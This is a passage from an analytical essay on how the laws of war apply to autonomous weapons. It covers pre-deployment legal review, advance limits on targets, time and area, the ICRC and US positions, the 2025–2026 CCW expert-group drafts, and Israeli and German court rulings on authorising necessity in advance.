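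Corn would therefore move the main check to before an army fields the weapon. The military would first define the weapon's task and purpose, such as finding and suppressing enemy air defences. The state would then set standards of legal compliance, test the weapon against them and refuse to field it if it failed or if nobody could verify the results. He would demand more confidence in the weapon than in a new soldier, partly because commanders can do little to correct it later. He also thinks that experts can examine and debug software far more thoroughly than anyone can examine a human mind.

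Debugging works well for a weapon like the Harpy, whose engineers can inspect its signature library and matching thresholds. A learned model has no line of code that explains why it mistook a tractor for a tank. Engineers can measure how often it makes such mistakes and retrain it, but this is more like testing a recruit than fixing a program. By Corn's own standard, an army should not field such a model unless its test results are good enough without an explanation of its mistakes.

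Corn's argument also weakens Schmitt and Thurnher's. They treat the order to deploy as the decisive human judgement, while Corn thinks the commander who gives it must take the weapon's reasoning largely on faith. Schmitt and Thurnher's account is better suited to a predictable weapon such as the Phalanx. Corn's is better suited to a street-fighting weapon whose behaviour is learned, because the infantry officer who receives it would have to rely on other people's tests.

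### What a legal review would have to establish

Legal review of weapons already provides a check before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it whenever a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, lawyers had to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Corn wrote in 2016 that very few states had a robust review programme, and he suspected that many buyers assumed the producing country had checked.

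The usual review covers only the weapon's normal or expected use, and the treaty's negotiators recorded that states need not foresee every possible misuse. Under the US Air Force's instructions, as Schmitt and Thurnher quote them, lawyers look for a specific legal ban. If they find none, they must consider whether the weapon is calculated to cause superfluous injury and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. Schmitt and Thurnher would usually leave proportionality and precautions out of the review, because both depend on the circumstances of an attack.

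That omission is harmless for a rifle because the soldier carrying it will apply the missing rules. With an autonomous weapon, the software may have to estimate how many civilians are nearby and break off the attack if there are too many. A review that ignored this function would miss the part of the weapon most likely to cause an unlawful death. Corn's proposal helps because a precise task gives reviewers a setting in which to test the weapon. They could find out whether it counts civilians accurately and stays within its limits, though they still could not decide whether a future attack would be proportionate.

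For a learned model that engineers have frozen, reviewers would need evidence about the exact version the army will use. They would need error rates for the expected terrain, weather and targets, and for an enemy trying to deceive the weapon. They would also need enough trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it errs less than once in 1,000 encounters. This applies only to encounters like those in the trials, so trials in the desert would provide almost no evidence about how often the weapon would err in a town.

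An update makes some of this evidence obsolete. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that any significant modification requires a new review, and the Air Force's instructions also cover planned modifications. Adding one radar signature to a Harpy's library has fairly predictable results, but retraining an image recogniser on new pictures of military lorries might also change how it classifies ambulances, so testers would have to repeat the old trials as well as run new ones.

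A weapon that keeps learning in the field is a harder problem, because after a week it may no longer behave like the weapon the lawyers reviewed. Schmitt and Thurnher predicted that autonomous weapons would learn from their surroundings, but did not explain how their rule on modifications applies when a weapon modifies itself. If the rule applies in the same way, either reviewers must establish beforehand that learning cannot take the weapon outside the limits they tested, or the state must freeze the model and review each new version. Lundgren and Wood doubt that a continually changing weapon could pass the required tests, which suggests that states will usually have to freeze the model.

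### Machines that need not fire in fear

Waiting can reduce doubt about a target, and an uncrewed weapon that waits risks only equipment, not a soldier's life. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that engineers could program such a weapon to hold fire until someone shot at it, or even to sacrifice itself to reveal that a person was a combatant. Cyber defence software could likewise reduce doubt by first warning an intruder and striking back only if the intrusion continued.

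This is the most attractive part of the comparison with soldiers, but supporters do not think the law generally requires such patience. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters on sight, without waiting for a threat. Corn would give machines the same authority, though he accepts that hesitation would not put them in mortal danger. Attacking on sight also helps an army keep the initiative, and he fears that an enemy who knew machines had to wait would exploit the delay. He does want machines to be able to offer an enemy the chance to surrender when the mission calls for it.

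The duty of precaution may nevertheless require some patience. Schmitt and Thurnher include the weapon's survival among the military considerations that determine which precautions are feasible. A commander might therefore keep an expensive aircraft at a safe height, but would have less excuse for not sending a cheap drone closer to check who was in a building.

Leys would go further during an international crisis, before either side has launched an armed attack. He proposes that a swarm of autonomous weapons should take the first hit unless the attack threatens human life. In his example, a swarm patrolling a disputed border detects that a missile battery's radar has locked on to it and calculates that it will lose 5 to 10 per cent of its drones. The drones could take evasive action but could not fire until the missile had exploded. The state would then have evidence of a real attack and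 could keep its response in proportion to the actual damage.

Leys proposes this as a rule that states should adopt, not as existing law. It suits a large swarm that can lose some drones and continue its mission. It would be much less attractive to a state with a single costly aircraft, or to one whose enemy could destroy the whole swarm at once.

### When only equipment is at risk

The same reasoning raises doubts about the need to claim self-defence. Once a war has begun, a drone may attack an enemy radar because the radar is a military objective, so the drone's operators do not need to claim self-defence. They may need to do so on a peacetime patrol, or if their orders allow them to fire only in self-defence.

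A crewed aircraft may have the right to destroy an anti-aircraft radar that is guiding weapons towards it. Lin (2016), in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, asks whether the American rules would let an operator do the same to defend an armed drone, and says he has no opinion on the right answer.

The wording of unit self-defence could cover the drone. *Unit Self-Defence* (Henderson and Cavanagh, 2014) describes it as a commander's right to defend the unit or other national units, and a drone is part of its unit's equipment. The purpose of the right fits the drone less well, because *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* (Trumbull, 2012) connects it with the commander's responsibility to protect troops, and nobody is aboard the drone.

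Commanders could still use force to protect a drone if people depended on it. The American rules, as Lin quotes them, extend self-defence to other US forces in the vicinity. If a drone is warning a convoy of ambushes, anyone who shoots it down also endangers the convoy, so defending the drone may be a way of defending the soldiers.

The case for force is much weaker if the attack threatens only the machine. Leys argues that proportionality in self-defence may then require an autonomous weapon to hold fire when its response would endanger people. He acknowledges a contrary authority, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert group's statement of the international law on cyber operations. The manual assumes that an attack on property can amount to an armed attack. If so, the loss of a drone might sometimes entitle a state to use force, but the state would still have to show that its response was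 necessary and proportionate.

State practice points towards restraint in incidents involving uncrewed aircraft. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* reports that decision-makers on both sides of an incident regard these aircraft as less escalatory than craft that put their operators at risk. Its examples include incidents between Israel and Syria and between India and Pakistan. However, governments may hold back for political reasons without believing that the law obliges them to.

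### Trial, refusal and responsibility

Corn's comparison is weakest when an order or an attack is unlawful. A court can punish a soldier, and fear of punishment may restrain others, but nobody can punish a machine. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), which draws on Ukrainian military doctrine, classes uncrewed systems, including autonomous ones, as weapons or equipment. Under that classification, the people who use the machine have to answer for what it does.

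Schmitt and Thurnher accept this and see no gap in responsibility. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is an operator who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town. Their commanders are also responsible if they did nothing about a crime they knew of or, in some cases, should have known of. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, similarly argues that today's autonomous weapons are tools and that the operator who chose to use one is a better candidate for blame than the tool. It concedes that blaming the operator may seem unfair if the machine acted unpredictably.

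Corn would shift responsibility for unpredictable failures to the officials who approved the weapon. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts may convict commanders of subordinates' crimes that the commanders should have foreseen and failed to prevent. Corn would apply similar reasoning to procurement officials if they approved a weapon after plainly inadequate testing and its use then violated the law. He admits that the present doctrine does not cover them, since they do not command anyone who uses the weapon. On a related question, Schmitt and Thurnher argue that designers would not be guilty of war crimes unless they specifically designed the weapon to commit them.

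A soldier's ability to refuse an order is harder to replace. The Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov was able to block the launch of a nuclear torpedo near Cuba in 1962 because the procedure required his consent. Engineers could program a weapon to reject certain commands, such as an order to attack a marked hospital. But whoever controls the software could remove that restriction, whereas a government that wanted its soldiers to attack the hospital would have to persuade or frighten them.

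Human Rights Watch similarly warned that dictators could use robots against their own people without fear of mutiny. As Schmitt and Thurnher reply, human emotions have also driven massacres, but soldiers may refuse an order because they know it is illegal, whatever they feel about the victims. Soldiers also fail to stop one another. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45 per cent of American soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. These figures are a reason to keep better records of attacks, which a machine could do, but better records would not make up for losing soldiers who can refuse.

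### Situations that nobody foresaw

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that testing before use cannot cover every situation. But they argue that people also meet unexpected events in combat, and that the legal standard for both people and machines is reasonableness, not perfection. The comparison leaves out how errors spread. If one gunner misreads an unfamiliar signal, others may read it correctly, but a thousand weapons with identical software may all make the same mistake on the same day. An enemy who discovers the mistake can also provoke it deliberately.

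People can also respond to surprises in ways that a test score may not measure. A patrol that finds a wedding party on the road where it expected an enemy column can stop, ask questions and call headquarters. An autonomous weapon could also signal for help, but only if it detected a problem and still had a radio link.

Supporters of this view rely heavily on where a military uses the weapon. Corn notes that neither a landmine nor a Phalanx naval gun can tell a civilian from a soldier. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, while the Phalanx has caused no similar outcry because it fires at fast, low-flying objects at sea, which are very likely to be missiles. He thinks proportionality would raise little concern where there are few or no civilians, but a weapon for a city centre would need very different abilities.

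*Warfare* takes a stricter position than Schmitt and Thurnher did in 2013. It holds that nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon unless it could understand the context for using force and distinguish combatants from civilians. Read literally, this would rule out their example of a weapon that cannot make that distinction but is used in an empty desert. The entry still supports reasonable limits on use rather than a ban in advance.

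Corn expects some resistance from commanders. US Army doctrine tells them to explain what they want to achieve and leave subordinates free to deal with unexpected problems. This approach depends on trust that commanders and subordinates build by working together, and Corn doubts that commanders will readily extend that trust to a machine whose judgement they cannot shape.

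## The view that people can decide in advance by setting limits

Commanders can limit an autonomous weapon to one kind of target, a small area, a short time and a few strikes without shaping how it processes information. Some lawyers and governments think such limits are enough to satisfy the law. In their view, the people who activate the weapon exercise the necessary judgement, provided the limits are tight enough for that judgement still to fit the facts when the weapon strikes.

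Suppose an officer wants to stop enemy tanks from crossing a valley, and has a drone that can hunt for tanks by itself. The officer studies recent pictures, sees no civilians, and confines the drone to four square kilometres, twenty minutes and two strikes. The officer does not know which tanks the drone will hit, but has considered nearly everything it could do. If the same drone searched the whole province for a week, the officer would mostly be guessing what it would do.

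Supporters of this view agree with Schmitt and Thurnher that nobody has to choose each target, and with Lieblich and Benvenisti that a person must make the legal judgement. Lieblich and Benvenisti would still describe the officer's advance decision as bound discretion, but the limits leave so few possible cases that the officer can consider them all beforehand.

### When an attack begins

Most of the law's duties apply to an "attack", so it matters when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that starts when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, because the weapon acts by itself afterwards. It also cites the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when the mine explodes.

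The first argument is partly circular, since it places the start of the attack at the moment when people can judge it. Sari puts more weight on the moment when the weapon finds a particular target. The disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem, because on either account an attacker must do everything feasible to call off a strike that has become unlawful. Careful judgement at activation is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient.

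### What each limit is for

The limit on targets helps the officer comply with the rule of distinction. The drone's target must be lawful at the moment of impact, so the officer needs targets whose legal status is unlikely to change before then. An object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. A civilian bus becomes one by use while it carries soldiers to the front, and is a civilian object again once it returns to carrying civilians.

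Objects that are military by nature are also easier for sensors to recognise. The ICRC points out that an enemy submarine does not sound like a merchant ship, whereas a truck borrowed by soldiers may look just like one carrying fleeing civilians. But some armies build ambulances on the same armoured hull as their troop carriers, which can make the two hard to tell apart. Even a tank is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time, which may not be true of one that has been rusting in a field for a year.

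Limits on area and duration help meet several legal tests at once because they keep the officer's information current. An officer who knows who was in one valley ten minutes ago does not know who will be in the next valley tomorrow. These limits also matter in self-defence, where the need for force may end while the weapon is still searching for targets.

Proportionality is much easier to judge if the officer uses the drone only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. If no civilian harm is expected, the attack cannot be disproportionate, however small the military advantage. The officer then has to answer a question of fact instead of weighing lives against military gains. But a strike may also cause civilian harm outside the area where it lands. For example, an attack on a military generator could cut off a hospital's electricity. The ICRC counts such indirect effects wherever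 and whenever they occur, as long as the attacker could reasonably foresee them.

A limit on the number of strikes caps the harm if the officer has misjudged the situation. It also prevents the weapon from continuing after it has achieved its purpose. Suppose an air force sends loitering munitions against a chain of radars to open a path for its bombers. According to the ICRC, the air force may weigh the civilian harm from each strike against that strike's contribution to the whole operation. Once three strikes have opened the path, a fourth may contribute very little. If the strikes do not belong to a single operation, the air force has to justify each one separately.

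Supervising a weapon and being able to deactivate it help users meet their duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor the weapon and switch it off in time. If they cannot, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that turns it off when it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched. An army may not use the weapon's autonomy as an excuse to omit a precaution, such as warning the inhabitants, that another weapon would have allowed.

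These limits work only if the weapon cannot change them. If it can enlarge its own search area or add trucks to its list of targets, the officer has approved only how the mission begins.

### The Red Cross proposals

In a position paper first published in October 2025 and later updated, the ICRC proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. States could use other autonomous weapons only within limits on targets, duration, area and scale, only where there were no civilians or civilian objects, and only with effective supervision.

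To satisfy the first ban, users would have to know how the weapon's sensors work and how darkness, weather or deception might affect them. Commanders already need similar knowledge about guided bombs, because smoke can block a laser and an enemy can send false satellite signals. The ICRC is especially doubtful about complex swarms, whose behaviour can emerge from how the drones interact. It notes that people can predict this behaviour only as a range of probabilities.

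A weapon can be lawful even if its effects can be predicted only as probabilities. Artillery crews do not know where each shell will land, but they know how widely their shells scatter, and the law lets them fire on that basis. A swarm is different if testers do not know the probabilities, or if the probabilities change as soon as the enemy does something new.

The ban on targeting people is based on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier may be a lawful target one second and wounded or surrendering the next. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Some states understand a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A sensor may record much the same movement whether a soldier is putting down a rifle or getting ready to fire. Civilians who join the fighting lose their protection only while they take part, and someone stealing weapons from a base might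 be helping the enemy or just be a thief. An officer could not assess all these possibilities when activating the weapon. The ICRC adds that large numbers of such weapons could kill all the soldiers who had stopped fighting, which might breach the ban on denying quarter.

This argument is persuasive for a weapon that targets individual soldiers, but it doesn't support as sharp a distinction between people and objects as the proposal draws. A tank crew can also surrender, and a weapon that recognises only the tank will not detect the surrender. The ICRC's distinction is best understood as a workable approximation, because surrender is rarer and slower for tank crews than for soldiers on foot.

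The requirement that no civilians be present is also demanding. American forces used a land version of the Phalanx to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at their bases in Baghdad, a city of millions. Read literally, the proposal would forbid this, even though the gun protected people inside the bases and fired shells meant to explode before they fell on the city. A treaty would probably need an exception for defence against incoming munitions.

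Earlier treaties give some support to setting limits. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but it exempts weapons with fewer than ten if each bomb detects and attacks a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The history of landmines is less encouraging. States restricted mines in 1980 and added requirements for fencing, monitoring and limited working lives in 1996. A year later, most states decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them. The ICRC draws on both precedents, favouring limits for weapons aimed at objects and a ban for weapons aimed at people.

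### The Pentagon's standard

The American version leaves far more to the commander. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed forces to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN experts, the US government said that the appropriate level can vary between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

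The 2023 version of the directive also relies on limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or receive further instructions. But the directive sets no maximum time or area and does not confine weapons to targets that are military by nature. It would allow the officer's twenty-minute search of the valley and might also allow a search lasting several days, if senior officials had approved the weapon and the commander judged the longer search lawful.

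This flexibility is useful because the same two-hour limit could be needlessly short over an empty ocean and recklessly long over a road full of refugees. But "appropriate" gives a reviewer little to measure a decision against. The directive is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or other states.

The United States has defended similar wording abroad. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the American delegation at the UN talks refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The delegation argued that existing law does not require control and that the term could needlessly restrict legitimate capabilities. Good faith alone would be a weaker test than the one in *Galić*, which also requires reasonable use of the available information, because an attacker can be sincere but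 careless. Adding "care" might close that gap, depending on how courts and armies understood it.

The limits matter more as militaries try to use these weapons in more places. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American AI policy group ARI, argues that autonomy itself is less urgent than the spread of modern AI into operations that earlier, more bounded systems didn't cover. A flexible standard may have produced cautious results with ship defences partly because there are few civilians at sea.

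### Advance control directives

An underwater drone may be out of contact for days, so no supervisor can correct it. The Australian researcher Kate Devitt has proposed that commanders deliberate beforehand and record the result in an advance control directive. She took the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. She suggests these directives for operations too fast for human attention or too slow for anyone to stay alert.

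For the underwater drone, such a directive might name the class of enemy submarine, define the patrol area and set an expiry date. It might tell the drone to hold fire if it detects a second vessel nearby, and to surface for orders if it has heard nothing for 48 hours. It could also record who approved the mission, what they knew and why they accepted the remaining risks. This record would be for the people who must approve the mission or examine it later, since the drone needs only the instructions.

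A written directive has advantages over a target profile and a launch order. Commanders who have to write down what would change their minds are more likely to think about it. They can also make instructions conditional instead of setting one threshold for every case.

The medical comparison is less helpful when circumstances change. If a patient's instructions do not quite fit the illness, a doctor and relatives at the bedside can discuss what the patient would have wanted, but a drone has no one beside it to work out what the commander would have wanted. Patients also decide about their own bodies, while a commander decides about other people's lives. The ICRC's position paper does not discuss Devitt's proposal, but it holds that instructions issued before an attack are not enough precaution by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues. On that view, a directive can support a lawful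 decision to launch a weapon that will be out of contact, but the commander must also show that keeping contact was not feasible or that very little could change.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", including whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it after each round of talks.

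In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, the number had risen to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

#### From the December draft to the September report

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 came close to the view that people can judge in advance. It said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed for compliance with the law, and listed measures states should take to ensure it. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after several changes in the last week.

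| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The requirement survived, but the chair described it as "control and human judgment" |
| Legal assessment | A human assesses legal obligations within a responsible chain of command | Still in the draft on 1 September |
| Limits on use | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Still in the draft on 1 September |
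| Military targets only | Use restricted to "military objects" within a defined perimeter | The restriction on targets had gone by July |
| Changes during a mission | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human | Survived in paragraph 36(d), with changes of wording |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Still in the draft on 1 September |
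| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | The chair removed this on 3 September |
| Investigation | States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents | The chair apparently shortened this on 3 September |

The entries for 1 September come from Human Rights Watch's statement to the experts, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The chair explained his later changes to the delegates on 3 September, in a meeting automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He announced no deletions among the measures on judgement and control, and split one in two to make its opening more prominent. After the report was adopted, he told states that it still specified how control and human judgement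 are exercised.

The position of the word "human" had been in dispute. Human Rights Watch urged the experts to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". The chair's later description attaches it only to "judgment", which looks like a concession to governments that, like the United States, objected to "human control". The change could matter because "control" by itself might include control by software. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation defended the original phrase during the talks, arguing that states need human control to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates the law.

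In August 2026 the ICRC asked the experts to restore the restriction on targets that was missing from the draft. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described this as a restriction to military objectives by nature, which is narrower than the "military objects" of the December draft. The ICRC also proposed a ban on weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Without these two additions, an army could limit an attack to twenty minutes and one street and still use a weapon that targets people or trucks borrowed for military use. The ICRC nevertheless considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

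According to the ICRC's working paper, the text also gained a provision between December and July that called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. The chair kept the provision in his September revision but explained what each term required. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand these weapons into a duty to ensure that people can understand them. The new duty is easier to meet, because providing a manual might satisfy it even if nobody reads it.

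The paragraph on investigations was cut back for a different reason. The chair told delegates that the last accountability paragraph, whose counterpart in the December draft covered investigations, now contained only "the essence that is needed" and did not interfere in states' internal matters. Governments were therefore more willing to describe how people should judge before a strike than how they should examine it afterwards.

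#### A definition that covers limited weapons

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. The engagement must result in loss of life. Before the group adopted the report, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, not its intended purpose or main function, according to another United Nations transcript.

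He also distinguished between cases where the people carrying out an attack choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and cases where they choose only a category, such as tanks, and let the system select which ones to attack. In the second case the system still meets the definition, so the officer's drone is an autonomous weapon however tight its limits. This prevents governments from avoiding the rules by arguing that whoever wrote the target profile had already chosen the targets.

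In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari criticises the words "operating together". The December draft required the parts to be functionally integrated, which he reads as covering only components that the weapon needs to work. The new phrase could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine fires, and the roles change as the battle develops. People may be unable to say beforehand which machines will make up the weapon.

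An officer who relies on limits can study the sensor on one drone and learn that it fails in fog. Judging a strike in advance is harder if any of fifty sensors might supply the target. The officer would then have to limit which machines may take part, as well as where and when they may act.

#### The November conference

Few governments regarded the September text as ideal. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase. It also read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. That reading is almost exactly the view that people may decide in advance. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

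Austria wanted the reverse. At a preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption, it complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. Russia repeated that human control is important and that each state should choose its form. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to bring advantages. China and the United Kingdom both wanted a new mandate that could win consensus. These statements are in the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China's support for human control is also less definite than it sounds, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's approach leaves "ample room for interpretation".

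Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks but was enough to start negotiating a treaty. The member states had to decide whether to start negotiations at their review conference in Geneva in November.

On 21 November 2026, states gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

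The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts must now draft an instrument, whereas before they only had to formulate elements for one, but the states that opposed a treaty can still insist in 2028 that the result be voluntary. Until then, a commander's duty to set limits comes from the existing laws of war and national policy, and governments disagree about how much those laws require.

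### How long an advance judgement lasts

The officer's judgement about the valley depends on several facts, some of which will change sooner than others. A tank will probably still be a military objective next month, but the front line may move within a day, and a family can drive into the valley in five minutes. The judgement lasts only as long as the shortest-lived of these facts, so a time limit that suits the target's legal status may be far too long for the people nearby.

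In a simple model, the chance that civilians enter the search area rises with both the length of the search and the size of the area. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). For the officer's twenty-minute search, the chance is about 3 per cent. It rises to 22 per cent over two and a half hours, which is how long a Harpy can search, and to 91 per cent over a full day. If the drone searched an area nine times as large with similar traffic, the chance would be about 26 per cent in just twenty minutes.

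The vehicle may stay far from any tank, so not every arrival leads to an unlawful strike. But civilians do not arrive at random. They flee together when a battle starts, return together when it stops, and sometimes run towards an explosion to help the injured. The drone's first strike may therefore change the facts on which the officer approved the second, so a limit of one strike, followed by a fresh look at the valley, may protect civilians better than a shorter search with two strikes.

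A judgement about using a weapon can remain valid for longer when civilians are far away. The crew of a warship far from shipping routes, for example, can rely on the same judgement about its air-defence gun for many hours. This supports the American objection to a single fixed limit. The objection is weaker on land, because an officer there usually lacks the information that would justify a long search.

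### Who notices when the judgement no longer holds

If the drone sends pictures and can receive orders, the officer may notice the family's car and stop the attack. If the drone is out of contact, it has to detect the change itself. It can easily check a clock, its position or the strength of a signal, but it cannot detect that the two governments have agreed on a ceasefire. It also may not recognise the car as a reason to hold fire unless someone planned for cars. People at headquarters may know about the ceasefire and the car but be unable to tell the drone.

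An expiry time is valuable because it takes effect without anyone having to notice a problem. In 1907 states agreed on such a rule for drifting naval mines, which had to become harmless within an hour of whoever laid them losing control of them. The officer's drone could likewise return or disarm itself after twenty minutes unless someone renewed its authority. The mission would then end if the officer were dead, distracted or cut off.

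A time limit does not help if circumstances change soon after launch. If a ceasefire begins two minutes after launch, the drone could still break it during the remaining eighteen minutes. A shorter limit reduces this danger but does not remove it. Self-destruct mechanisms also sometimes fail, so the ICRC asks for a backup.

Military pressure is likely to loosen the limits. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely controlled one. A weapon therefore often most needs to act alone where nobody can correct it. A commander could respond by sending several drones on short missions, with new pictures before each launch, instead of one drone on a long mission. That would require more flights and might let some tanks through. A reviewer who later asked whether the long mission was lawful would have to decide whether the safer short missions had been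 feasible.

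## Whether a judgement of necessity can be written in advance

An officer who sends a drone into one valley for twenty minutes has few situations to foresee. If the drone covered a larger area or flew for longer, it would need instructions for many more situations, including how to judge when force is necessary and how much civilian harm is excessive. In cases that did not involve autonomous weapons, courts in Israel and Germany have considered whether a government can settle such questions in advance.

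### Interrogators and hijacked airliners

*Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999) concerned how Israel's General Security Service interrogated terrorism suspects. Internal directives let interrogators use physical force, such as violent shaking, if they considered it immediately necessary to save lives. No statute authorised this. The government relied on the criminal-law defence of necessity, which protects people who commit an offence because nothing else would avert serious harm. It argued that if an interrogator who shook a suspect to find a ticking bomb would commit no crime, his superiors could tell him in advance when to do it.

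Israel's Supreme Court held that the necessity defence concerns a person's "improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", which a court assesses afterwards, and that it cannot give officials a general power for future cases. Only parliament could create such a power, and the judges took no position on whether it should. An interrogator who used force without authority could still plead necessity at trial, and the Attorney-General could issue guidelines on when not to prosecute.

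The Supreme Court of Israel therefore decided the narrower question of where authority can come from, not whether anyone can describe necessity in advance. It quoted two scholars, Kremnitzer and Segev, who say the defence exists because no one can write accurate rules for varied and unexpected emergencies. But they add that if the circumstances are known and may recur, there is no reason not to set out rules beforehand. A missile approaching a warship is a known emergency that may recur.

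The German case concerned a January 2005 law on hijacked aircraft. Parliament passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled Frankfurt in a hijacked plane and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would avert the danger. Pilots first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft.

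Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the section in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) for two reasons. The constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in disaster relief, so the federal parliament had no power to pass the section. The section also violated the right to life and human dignity of innocent people on board, because the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. The judges held that the passengers' lives were owed the same protection even if they were doomed anyway.

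The judges also doubted that a minister could establish the facts in time. A pilots' association told them that the hijackers' aims could generally only be guessed at until the end, and cabin crew added that the situation on board could change within seconds. The judges had no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one carrying only attackers, because people who meant no harm could easily show it by turning away or landing, and attackers who carried on were responsible for any remaining doubt.

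This judgment gives little support to the idea that a human decision makes force lawful. Section 14(3) already required a minister to decide on each aircraft, and the Federal Constitutional Court still found it unconstitutional. Like the Israeli judges, the German judges distinguished permission given beforehand from judgement afterwards. They left open how criminal law should treat someone who ordered an aircraft shot down anyway.

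Neither judgment applies easily to war. Soldiers in an armed conflict already have authority to attack military targets, and the rule of proportionality allows some civilian deaths. The German judges expressly confined their reasoning to deployments "outside of a state of war". The two cases are more relevant to an armed robot guarding a public building in peacetime. Under the Israeli court's reasoning, a government could not turn the defence that a human guard might raise at trial into a standing instruction for the robot. The government would need a statute, and in Germany that statute could not authorise the deliberate killing of bystanders.

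### The same program in two places

The following figures are invented for illustration. A ship's air-defence system fires at every contact it flags. It flags 99 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

In a busy strait in peacetime, one contact in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million contacts, the system flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of flagged contacts are hostile. In a war zone that most civilian traffic has left, one contact in five is hostile. Out of 1,000 contacts there, the system flags 198 of the 200 hostile ones and, on average, fewer than one of the 800 harmless ones, so about 99.6 per cent of flagged contacts are hostile.

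If *h* is the share of contacts that are hostile, the chance that a flagged contact is hostile is

0.99*h* / (0.99*h* + 0.001(1 − *h*)).

Suppose that mistakenly firing on an airliner would kill 300 people, and holding fire during a real attack would kill 30 sailors. If the chance that the contact is hostile is *p*, the expected deaths are 300(1 − *p*) from firing and 30*p* from holding fire. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths only if *p* is above 300/330, or about 91 per cent.

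| | Busy strait | War zone |
|---|---|---|
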